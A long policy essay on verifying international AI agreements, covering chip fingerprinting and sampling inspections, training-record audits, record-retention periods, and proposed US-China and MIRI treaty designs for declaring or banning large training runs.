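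An analyst who received the missile notice of 25 April could add one to the March total and check the result against the September total. Belarus's notice of 2 August 2017 gave a figure of 12,700 troops for the Zapad exercise, but analysts had no comparable account to check it against. OSCE members exchange information about their units every year, but a list of units doesn't show which soldiers will take part in which exercise. The Zapad notice was hard to check even though it came six weeks before the exercise, while a missile notice could come five days after the event and still be useful. A list of AI clusters might partly provide a baseline for checking notices of training runs.

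Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest nuclear safeguards or in the strongest verification systems the two countries used, including New START's. The two countries' systems also detected the few known attempts at serious violations of the treaties they covered. But verifying New START was easier than an AI authority's task would be, because missiles are large, last for decades and mostly stay at known bases.

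### Suspension and expiry

The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. Russia ended its data exchanges and notices, but promised to respect the treaty's limits and to keep announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The United States withheld its own data in response, and in June 2023 it stopped sending most notices and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors.

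The United States could still count silos and submarines by satellite, but it could not see how many warheads each missile carried. In its compliance report for 2024, the State Department could not confirm that Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads all year. It thought Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number for part of the year. An inspection might not have settled the total either, but it would have checked Russia's figures for individual missiles.

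The database also went out of date. Russia's last six-monthly data described its forces on 1 September 2022, so the list was almost three and a half years old when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had stopped sending the notices that would have kept it current three years before the expiry. The expiry ended both sides' legal duty to exchange data, send notices and admit inspectors. Putin had offered in September 2025 to observe the numerical limits for another year, but his offer did not restore the inspections.

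## Checking a training run after it has ended

Inspectors who arrive after a training run has ended depend on records made during the run. Otherwise they have only the finished weights, which reveal little about how much computation produced them. By contrast, American inspectors could check Russia's notices about its missiles because the missiles were still at the base when they arrived.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way to create such traces and check a sample of them. Other researchers have since tested parts of the scheme, but nobody appears to have built all of it.

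### From a chip to a training record

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a piece of the weights, which changes with every update. In the proposal, the chip's firmware (its built-in software) occasionally pauses the work, at random moments so that the developer cannot prepare. It then copies that piece to the developer's storage and saves a hash of it, a short string computed from the data. Anyone with the copy can recompute the hash, but nobody can feasibly find different data that gives the same one.

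The developer keeps what Shavit calls a training transcript. It contains the code and settings, the training data in the order the model saw them, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals. To protect its secrets, the developer gives the authority only hashes of these files.

Inspectors then pick chips at random from a register of who owns each one. They check the serial number, look for physical tampering and read the fingerprints, either at the data centre or at a neutral site. For every fingerprint, the developer must supply a transcript that explains it. A cluster with no outside connection that both sides trust repeats part of the training and compares the result with the weights from the chip. A fingerprint that no transcript explains points to an undeclared run.

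Developers would need to keep transcripts of small runs too, because a fingerprint does not show the size of the run it came from. A developer that had deleted the records of a small experiment could not prove that the experiment was small.

The register of chips has to begin at the factory. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make sufficiently advanced chips, so Shavit thought governments could count the chips there and record each later sale. Random inspections help check that the declarations are complete, since they can turn up a run that nobody declared, and the transcripts are used to check that the declarations are correct.

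Logging on the chip still needs development, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in June 2025 would take one to five years. NVIDIA set a partial precedent by using firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips. But firmware cannot easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computation, such as climate modelling, and Shavit expected governments to exempt some chips until somebody solved this problem. An agreement also has to specify which types of chip it covers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, considers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether developers could break the rules with consumer chips.

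### How many chips to inspect

Suppose that a share q of the chips on the register took part in an undeclared run. A randomly chosen chip has a probability of 1 − q of having had no part in it. If inspectors choose s chips, the probability that none of them took part is about (1 − q)ˢ, so the probability of finding at least one that did is:

P ≈ 1 − (1 − q)ˢ

If 2% of the chips took part in the training run and inspectors check 150 at random, they have a chance of 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%, of finding at least one that took part. The IAEA's formula for how many cans of plutonium to check gives the same sample size, 150, for a 95% chance of finding at least one of 2,000 suspect chips among 100,000.

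The total number of chips affects q, although it does not appear in the formula. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days occupies about 32,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. If the total stock is one million chips, q is 3.2%, and inspectors need to check 92 chips for a 95% chance of detection. If the stock is ten million, they need to check about 930.

The calculation assumes that the logs are intact, that the register is complete and that inspectors choose chips at random. An incomplete register is the most serious problem. If every chip used in the run is missing from it, as smuggled chips probably would be, q is zero among the chips that inspectors can choose, and no number of inspections will help. Missing logs are less serious: if half the chips involved have no usable fingerprint, q falls from 2% to 1%, and 150 inspections have a 78% chance of success. The calculation also fails if the owner can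 predict which chips inspectors will pick.

A chip may also have nothing to show after a short run. Shavit assumes one fingerprint every ten days on average, at random intervals, so the chance that a chip has saved at least one in t days is:

1 − e^(−t/10)

The chance of finding the run is 95% after 30 days but only 26% after three. Training faster would not help a developer avoid detection, because it would need more chips. A 30-day run on 2% of the chips would need 20% of them to finish in three days, and 150 inspections would then find it more than 99.9% of the time.

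The table gives Shavit's estimates of the yearly inspections needed for a 90% chance of catching a 30-day run.

| Threshold | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | – | 58 |

The estimates assume H100s running at peak speed. At 40% utilisation, the same run would occupy two and a half times as many chips, so inspectors would need to check fewer of them. But the estimates apply only to runs of at least twice the threshold, because a fingerprint taken before a run crosses the threshold is also consistent with a run that stayed below it.

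Lowering a threshold tenfold therefore requires about ten times as many inspections, which supporters of moving from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP should take into account. That many inspections may still be feasible. Shavit estimated that catching runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

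### Checking the record

Repeating a whole training run would cost as much as the run itself, so inspectors would repeat only a few segments between checkpoints. Baker and colleagues say a record checked this way must be faithful, meaning that running the declared program gives the claimed results. It must also be unique, meaning that the developer could not feasibly have produced the record without running that program.

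In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tried to meet both requirements. For uniqueness, they derive the model's random starting weights and the order of its training data from a hash of the dataset. Changing one item changes the whole order, so a developer would find it very hard to afterwards invent another dataset that leads to the same trained weights.

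The test for faithfulness relies on the fact that a model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. If a developer claims to have used certain documents between two checkpoints, the model should be noticeably better at predicting them at the second checkpoint than at the first. Checking 1% of the data with the new tests takes about 1.3% as much computing power as the training. The main experiments used a small model with 124 million parameters, but the effect was clearer in larger models.

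This test cannot find extra data, since inspectors don't know which documents to try. Repeating the segment that contains them can reveal the addition, and in one experiment this exposed an addition of only 5% from a different source. Modest additions in a few segments could still escape detection. They hardly change total compute, so this matters more for a rule about dangerous data than for a compute threshold. Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem because the model produces the data during training, so the developer cannot fix their order beforehand. Choi and colleagues left this unsolved, and developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

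Repeated segments also rarely end at exactly the same weights, because computers round numbers at each step and different chips add them in different orders. Inspectors have to allow some difference, but if they allow too much, they will accept false records. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at the company Gensyn avoided these differences in *OPEN-1B* (2026) by fixing the order of every calculation. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 48 H100s in about a month, hashed every step, and released a checkpoint for every hundredth step. Anyone can repeat a step on ordinary hardware and get exactly the same result.

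However, training took about five times as long as it would have with standard software. A developer that expected to spend $140 million on a run would be very unlikely to spend $700 million to make it easier to audit. The run was also tiny by frontier standards, at about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP by the hardware-based formula. *OVIG* (2026), a study of verifying outsourced training, describes exact repetition as difficult to use where developers have optimised training for speed.

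*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) greatly reduces the computation needed for verification by giving most of the work to the developer. A program running alongside the training software takes a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and repeats a random sample of updates during the run. It produces a certificate that outsiders can check without repeating the training. When 1% of updates were repeated, training a two-billion-parameter model took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The system detected nearly all changes to the data that were large enough to corrupt a model, and in theory an honest record always passes.

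The weakness is that the checking program runs on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge or alter it. That assumption may be good enough for their purpose of letting researchers trust one another's results, but it is much harder to rely on if the developer has a government's resources.

An auditor can also check a training run after it ends, provided that the developer can no longer edit the record. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a scheme in which a company that fine-tunes a model for a client seals its records before the auditor randomly chooses which steps to repeat. A few random checks will almost certainly expose a largely invented record but may well miss a handful of altered steps. If the auditor repeats ten of 200 steps, the chance of choosing at least one false step is 41% when ten steps are false and above 99.9% when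 half are.

Xia and colleagues also tried concentrating the checks on steps that looked unusual. This cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests. In another, where none of the false steps ranked among the most unusual, the audit took 38% longer. They set the number of checks using knowledge of which steps were false, which a real auditor would not have. They also exactly reproduced 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion.

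Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually remove the need for a cluster that both sides trust. They let a developer prove that it performed each training step correctly without revealing the data or weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that combine the proofs for single steps into one certificate for a whole run. But *OVIG* finds that these systems still require too much computation for the routine training of large models.

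### How long to keep the evidence

Nobody can add fingerprints to a run that is already over. A law that accepts declarations after training has begun must therefore require developers to keep records from the first day, before they have declared anything. The records must also survive until inspectors arrive. If the reporting window opens when training starts, the condition is:

retention period > reporting window + delay before inspection

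If the window opens later, such as when the run crosses a threshold, the retention period must also cover the time from the start of training until the window opens.

Suppose that a 30-day run starts on 1 March. The developer declares it on 15 March, the last day of a 14-day deadline, and inspectors arrive 60 days later, on 14 May. If the law lets the developer delete records after 30 days, all records from before 14 April may be gone, including those of the entire run. The developer would have broken no rule, but the inspectors would have nothing to check. A 90-day retention period would have preserved all the run's records.

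The table applies the same 60-day delay to earlier examples. The delay is illustrative, since none of these rules sets a date for inspection.

| Rule and example | Start of training to declaration | Records must last more than |
|---|---|---|
| EU notification, run started on the day of the decision | 14 days | 74 days |
| Proposed US quarterly filing, run started on 16 April | 90 days | 150 days |
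| California transparency report, run started on 10 March and model released on 1 September | 175 days | 235 days |

An undeclared run has no declaration date from which to count a retention period, so the evidence should last through several rounds of random inspections. If 2% of the chips took part and inspectors check 50 a month, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one of those chips in the first month and a 95% chance within three months. If the chips erased their logs every month, the chance would never rise above 64%.

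Storage cost is a poor reason for a short retention period. A chip that saves one 32-byte hash every ten days needs just over a kilobyte of storage a year. Checkpoints are much larger, at about five terabytes each for a model with 405 billion parameters, assuming 12 bytes per parameter. Keeping 200 of them for a year would cost about $240,000 at an illustrative $20 per terabyte per month, which is less than 0.2% of the cost of a $140 million run. The developer would also have to protect these extra copies from theft.

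*SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying scientists' training runs, reduces how much checkpoint data must be stored. After each pass through the training data, the scientist publishes a hash of that pass's checkpoints, keeps a few randomly drawn segments and deletes the rest. Developers of large language models may train on most of their data only once, so they would need to do this at shorter intervals. Someone other than the developer would also have to make the random draw, possibly before the authority had heard of the run. A public source of random numbers, which Xia and colleagues include in their full design, could solve this.

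Inspectors also need the chips, because repeating a segment of the training run may require the same type of hardware, and owners sell and scrap old chips. Shavit proposes requiring owners to report sales and losses to the register, and investigating any owner that loses a large number of chips at once.

### What inspectors can still find out

If the records survive, inspectors can establish the size of a run long after it ended. The transcript contains the figures they need to make the parameter-based estimate and compare it with the declared compute. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests a more direct method, in which chips produce signed measurements of the work they did during the run. These measurements could be enough for a rule that concerns only compute.

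The random inspections alone would give a much rougher estimate. If three of 150 chips have fingerprints from an undeclared run, the best estimate is that 2% of all chips took part, but the true share could plausibly be from 0.4% to 6%. In a stock of 100,000, that is between 400 and 6,000 chips. For a more precise estimate, inspectors would have to check more chips or obtain the transcript.

A verifier with full access to the records can also use Liu and Sharma's certificate to check whether the developer trained on a particular text and whether it left out a text that it claims to have excluded. An authority could use these checks to investigate a model that turned out to be dangerous.

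Responsibility is fairly easy to establish if the register is accurate, since it connects each chip to an owner. If the owner had rented the chip out, inspectors would also need the owner's customer records. Shavit would treat an owner's refusal to hand over a chip or a transcript as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

Checks made after a training run has ended can't prevent it. Inspectors also can't recall the model, because its owner can copy the weights undetectably and run them on consumer chips, as Shavit acknowledges. To catch a run before it is complete, he suggests that an authority inspect chips continuously and look for training that has used a fraction of the threshold amount of computing power. That would be difficult on a cluster of a million H100s, which can pass 10²⁶ FLOP in three days. The authority would probably also need to monitor the cluster's power or network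 traffic during the run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording network traffic as evidence.

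## Proposed agreements between states on large training runs

No treaty yet requires states to tell each other about large training runs. Some researchers propose that states keep developing AI but warn each other before each large run. Others would ban large runs and use declarations to supervise smaller ones.

### An exchange of warnings

Daley (2026) examines a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China in *Proving the Negative*, an August article for the defence website War on the Rocks. Each country would declare in advance every training run above a set amount of compute on the chips the agreement covers. A run above that amount would be forbidden unless the country had declared it and allowed monitoring.

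National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and cluster operators to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A technical body run jointly by the two governments would receive a narrow selection of these records, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for access to a site if the evidence suggested a violation. The governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what happens after one.

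Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and a Chinese company plans to start a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in June. If China declares it in March, the United States can't stop the run, but it has three months to prepare for a more capable Chinese model. Daley does not say how far ahead a country would have to declare a run, so a declaration on 31 May for a run starting on 1 June would also be "in advance", but it would barely help the United States prepare.

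The bargain depends on three conditions, which Daley assumes without trying to show that they hold: both governments will continue to develop AI, neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and being surprised would harm each of them more than secrecy would help.

### Why better monitoring can shrink an agreement

Daley mainly argues that monitoring and espionage are hard to separate. He draws on the scholars Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one state can expose the other's weaknesses. Missile silos are fairly easy to monitor because they are large, fixed and single-purpose. A fermenter is much harder to monitor because it can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain unrelated trade secrets. Daley places AI clusters somewhere between the two, since they are conspicuous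 but the same chips may serve customers one week and an intelligence agency the next.

To confirm that a run stayed below a threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips a cluster has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers would also reveal how quickly the country can mobilise computing power and which sites support its armed forces. Even brief reports, collected over a year, might show how often a laboratory starts new experiments, especially to an analyst who combines them with satellite images and job advertisements. The monitored state also has to consider what future AI systems could infer from data it hands over today.

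Better monitoring technology can make agreement harder if the inspected state fears it will be used for espionage. That state may restrict access, which leaves the other side less certain that it is complying. Politicians who dislike the agreement can use that uncertainty to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and increases the fear of espionage.

Daley uses the negotiation over a complete ban on nuclear tests as a historical example. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but no measurement could determine how many were enough. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive checks.

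The cycle is plausible, but states have sometimes broken it with simple engineering, such as the warhead covers used in New START inspections. Daley wants something similar for AI, which he calls "filterability". The monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from other information, and the monitored state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state. He also recommends joint technical tests before governments settle their positions. Scientists spent two decades on similar work for what became the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and AI would need a much faster process.

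He considers the timing of detection as important as its accuracy. If a monitor finds a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the system "provides information, not a warning". He therefore wants chips or clusters to report on their work during training, a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that start with stricter inspections or a loss of market access. A million H100s can pass 10²⁶ FLOP in three days, so the reports would have to arrive at least daily to leave any time for a response.

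### Six layers of evidence

In Baker and colleagues' framework, states would first declare who owns large clusters and how they use them. To check that the declarations are correct, monitors would confirm that each model came from the training its developer describes and that it has any properties the rules require, such as acceptable results on a safety test. To check that the declarations are complete, monitors would look for unexplained work at known data centres and for hidden collections of chips. Daley's agreement could omit the safety test, because its threshold concerns only compute.

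The framework has six layers, each a source of evidence. The descriptions below come from Baker and colleagues, and the timings are rough inferences from how each layer works.

| Layer | What it contributes | Readiness | How soon it could reveal a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records of the chip's own work, for confidential analysis | Some features are common, but secure versions may require new chips | During the run, if chips report continuously |
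| Network taps | Copies of the data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work | Engineers could add them to existing clusters, but the analysis is unsolved | Within hours or days |
| Analog sensors | Measurements such as power use, plus repetition of some declared work on trusted chips | Engineers could add them to existing clusters, but the methods need development | Within hours for unusual power use, longer for repeated work |
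| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff about false declarations or hidden sites | Could start soon | Before the run, during it, or never |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between different people's accounts | Could start soon | At the next round of interviews |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, informants and other secret sources | Already in use | Possibly while a site is under construction, but unpredictably |

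The layers that are ready can't be relied on to reveal anything by a particular date. An employee might report a secret run months before it starts, or never report it. The technical layers could work to a schedule, but Baker and colleagues expect cheats to be able to get around them until researchers make substantial progress. For instance, engineers need to be able to predict how much power the declared work should use before a power meter can show that an operator did more work than it declared. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely mainly on people and intelligence agencies, which are a weak basis for guaranteeing a warning.

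Baker and colleagues argue that each layer could verify compliance on its own if states built it fully. That condition is hard to meet for the technical layers, because a meter in a declared data centre records nothing about a hidden cluster. States would also need to know that every large group of chips was monitored.

Combining layers should help a great deal if they fail for different reasons. If each layer has a 50% chance of exposing a violation in time, six independent layers would catch it 98% of the time. If the layers failed in pairs, leaving three independent chances, the figure would be 88%. Some layers are likely to fail together. A government that chooses loyal staff for a secret project weakens both the interviews and the whistleblower programme, and network taps and analog sensors may depend on the same trusted computers for analysis.

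### A draft treaty that bans large runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter arrangement. The four researchers work at MIRI, which had also commented on the American reporting rule. They believe superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every cognitive task, could cause human extinction, and they want to prevent its development until researchers know how to make it safe, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement and press other countries to join.

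The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For models that already exist when the agreement takes effect, it bans further training above 10²³ FLOP. New runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval, and smaller ones are free of controls. The draft describes these figures as guesses that negotiators should revise.

These thresholds are very low by current standards. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 38 times as much compute as the ban allows, and DeepSeek's R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would also have been illegal. At 40% utilisation and an illustrative $2 per H100-hour, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.4 million and one of 10²² about $14,000. The duty to declare would therefore apply to many universities and small companies that the American and European thresholds exclude.

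Before a run in the middle band begins, the state must give a new international technical body all the training code and data and an estimate of the total compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the site and approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. They check that the developer uses only training techniques from an approved list. During training, the body can ask for copies of the model and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities.

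The draft sets no notice period for this declaration and hardly needs one, because the developer cannot lawfully start training until the inspectors sign. Declaring late mainly delays the developer's own run. The American and European rules need reporting windows because they let developers train without waiting for an answer.

### Registering clusters above 16 chips

The draft also requires states to declare every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. States must put these clusters in facilities open to inspection. A company could keep its chips and continue to run existing models on them, but it might have to move a small cluster into a larger, monitored data centre.

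| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Register every covered cluster, including its location, chips and connections | Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect |
| Update the register | At least every 90 days |
| Give notice of moving chips | At least 14 days before, with approval required |
| Respond to another state's concern | Acknowledge within 36 hours, explain within five days |
| Admit inspectors to a suspected site | Within 24 hours of a decision to inspect |
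| Give notice of leaving the agreement | 12 months before |

Inspectors would monitor declared clusters continuously. They could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and repeat some of the declared work. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, because training with current methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If the technical body could not tell what a cluster was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

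The choice of 16 chips follows from the thresholds. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of a small, unregistered cluster could therefore break the duty to declare fairly quickly, but a banned run would take years.

The procedure for inspecting suspected sites seems less well designed. An inspection needs the consent of the agreement's Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's council vote to stop it. The other country could still treat a refusal as a sign of a violation, as Baker and colleagues note nuclear inspectors can, but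 it would not learn what was inside the building.

### Warning compared with prohibition

Under Daley's agreement, a company that planned a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have to declare it, giving up some secrecy, but could then train the model. Under the MIRI draft, the same company would gain nothing by declaring it, because the run would be illegal anyway. Declarations under that draft serve mainly to show that permitted runs are small and that large clusters are being used for other work, so the agreement depends far more on finding undeclared activity.

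The draft's lower thresholds make that search harder. Scher and colleagues warn that better algorithms would make it harder still, because monitors would have to look for ever smaller clusters and eventually consumer computers. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make training more efficient. Daley's agreement does not restrict this research, so its threshold would become a poorer guide to which runs deserve a warning as algorithms improve.

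The proposals also differ in how they would punish cheating. Daley suggests stricter inspections and trade penalties, while the MIRI draft allows sanctions, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. Governments would want strong evidence before attacking another country. A ban therefore needs both faster and more certain detection than an agreement to exchange warnings, but speed and certainty often conflict.

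States could still adopt the proposals in sequence. Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual route to their agreement, which they present as a possible scenario and not a recommendation. In the second stage, the United States and China tell each other about major training runs and deployments beforehand, and confidentially exchange the locations and capacities of their data centres once a year. This stage is close to Daley's agreement without the penalties.

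### Finding clusters that nobody declared

Scher and colleagues estimate how quickly governments could find AI clusters of different sizes, with the aim of avoiding a repeat of Iraq's undeclared weapons programme. They calculate training times assuming 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation.

| Cluster size, in H100 equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | When governments would have registered it |
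|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The registration date for clusters of up to 1,000 chips is about when a banned run started on the first day would cross 10²⁴ FLOP. This resembles the IAEA's attempt to match its inspections to conversion times. The largest clusters could cross that threshold within hours, so monitors would need to be in place when the agreement took effect. None of the dates would be early enough to stop an unapproved run of 10²² FLOP.

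The dates are more targets than measurements, and they have no probabilities attached. They depend on governments having tracked clusters above 1,000 chips before the agreement starts, and then using their full legal powers to find the rest. The same dates apply to finding domestic clusters and to checking other countries' clusters. They seem optimistic for checking other countries, because a government running a secret project would be unlikely to use its police to help foreigners find it. Shavit's sampling method gives probabilities, but only for chips on the register.

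Satellite images and power data work best for finding large data centres. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find sites with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Differences in power use may explain this. At the 1.5 kilowatts per chip that Colossus used, 10,000 chips draw 15 megawatts, 1,000 draw 1.5 megawatts and 100 draw only 150 kilowatts. A factory with a legitimate need for electricity could also disguise a data centre, so Scher and colleagues suggest visiting sites such as aluminium smelters to confirm that they are still making aluminium.

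For smaller clusters, inspectors could compare declarations with chip sales records, as Chaudhry proposed for the American rule. This works less well for smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China by late 2025. They do not show how they arrived at this range, but even 100,000 H100s in one cluster could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about three hours. To find these chips, governments would need informants and knowledge of the black market more than customs forms.

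Whistleblowers might expose a project of any size, although a small project has fewer of them. Scher and colleagues cite a 2025 remark by David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the resources to develop a frontier model. Suppose each person in a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 150 people, the chance that somebody reports it is:

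1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 78%

If each of 20 people has a 1% chance of speaking out, the chance that at least one does is only 18%. The 1% is invented, and the calculation assumes that people act independently, which is unlikely among colleagues whom a government has picked for their loyalty. Still, a data centre needs builders, electricians and suppliers, so a large project would be hard to confine to a few trusted people. To make whistleblowing more likely, the MIRI draft would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families and void contracts that forbid them to speak.

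### Secrets, scattered chips and rival interests

The MIRI draft poses a more serious risk of leaking secrets than Daley's agreement. It requires developers to show all their training code and data to the technical body, with safeguards against copying. But it also requires the body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered, so an American company's training methods could end up with the Chinese government. Under Daley's filterability, information would be filtered before being passed on.

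Its authors would reply that inspectors could not take data away and that sensitive sites could have less intrusive monitoring. The approved list of techniques would also make the code less valuable, since everyone would use known methods. These answers are reasonable for a world that has agreed to stop racing. In the current competition, companies would probably accept only the narrower checks that Daley and Baker and colleagues favour, and those need technology that is not yet ready.

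A developer might also spread a run over many small groups of chips, perhaps in several countries, so that no single site looks important. Daley treats this mainly as a problem of adding up the parts and deciding who is responsible. The MIRI draft counts chips as one cluster if they work together, wherever they are, and restricts research into training across scattered sites. On the draft's assumptions, a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 13,000 H100s, or some 800 groups of 16, which would be very hard to hide and coordinate. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only a hundredth as many chips, so dispersal is a much bigger threat to the MIRI ban than to a rule about frontier models.

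The hardest objection to answer is that the countries may not want the same thing. If the leading country thinks being first will bring lasting dominance, it gives up part of its advantage by warning its rival. Daley accepts this and says that verification cannot create a common interest. Scher and colleagues respond that nobody would win such a race, because a superintelligence its makers could not control would threaten them as well. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to make governments agree.

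That argument depends on leaders believing the risk is real, and its proponents admit that the political will is missing. Baker and colleagues point out that it could appear quickly after a disaster or a near miss, as cooperation between the superpowers did after the Cuban Missile Crisis. This is a good reason to prepare the technology in advance, but not to expect an agreement, since a crisis may also make rivals more suspicious of each other.

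### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

The United States and China began seriously discussing AI risks in late 2026, but they do not seem to have discussed declaring training runs or clusters. In late September, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. China's foreign ministry also announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round planned for November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

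US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China AI dialogue might cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In November he added that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes these remarks. Testing before release could eventually give each government a reason to ask what the other is training, but the two can share test methods without revealing their plans.

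Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks, while Trump told the same summit that the United States would oppose any "globalist" regulation of the technology. It also notes that the details of the incident channel had not yet been settled. The two countries still disagreed about American limits on chip exports, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Those limits would complicate any joint inventory of chips, because China would have to reveal any chips it had obtained illegally.

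Unlike either proposed agreement, an incident channel would give no notice of a training run that went as planned, because governments use it only after something has gone wrong. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that the US-China relationship allows. In the same article, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

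Declarations of training runs would need the same preparation. The United States abandoned its proposed federal reporting rule in 2025, so it would have no routine source of declarations to share with China even if both governments wanted to exchange them.

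## Whether late declaration undermines verification

A government that learns of a training run after it has ended can no longer do anything about the training. It is tempting to conclude that a late declaration defeats the purpose of checking it. In steps, the argument is:

1. Verification should reveal a violation early enough for somebody to act.
2. Once a developer has finished a model, it can copy the weights, and nobody can reliably recall the copies.
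3. A declaration made near or after the end of training leaves no time to act before the model is finished.
4. Late declaration therefore defeats verification.

"Late" here covers both missed deadlines and lawful late ones. All three premises are partly true, but the conclusion is too strong.

### Time to act

Nuclear safeguards support the first premise, since the IAEA tries to inspect often enough to notice missing material before a state could turn it into a weapon. Baker thinks states must be able to catch cheats "quickly and reliably", because when verification is weak, states have less to fear from cheating, are more tempted to cheat before others do, and are less likely to be stopped.

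Only stopping a violation strictly requires detecting it before training ends. Late detection can still deter cheating, as long as punishment follows. It also does something to reduce the temptation to cheat first, because a government that expects to learn of a rival's model a month after completion has some reassurance, though less than one that expects to hear beforehand.

People who design AI agreements use verification for more than warning. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals. Seven include some way of monitoring chips while they run, four require an authority's approval before training, and five include audits of declared runs after training, which could never satisfy the first premise. Baker and colleagues also distinguish verification from enforcement. Under their definition, if inspectors establish in September that a run completed in June was three times its declared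 size, they have verified something, even though nobody can undo the training.

The premise is therefore true if the authority wants early warning, but not if it wants a basis for inspection or a record for later accountability. Settling for inspection and accountability seems too low a standard for a treaty that bans large runs, because states would soon leave it if they always learned of violations too late. That objection is much less convincing for a reporting law that lets developers train without waiting for an answer.

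### Copies and checkpoints

The second premise is mostly right, since a developer can copy weights like any other file. Baker and colleagues describe a possible exception, in which security features in chips might keep a model encrypted so that only similarly equipped chips could run it. Inspectors could then confirm that the model had not left a known group of machines, and an authority that discovered the model after training might still be able to contain it. But current versions of these features are probably not secure enough to rely on against a determined government.

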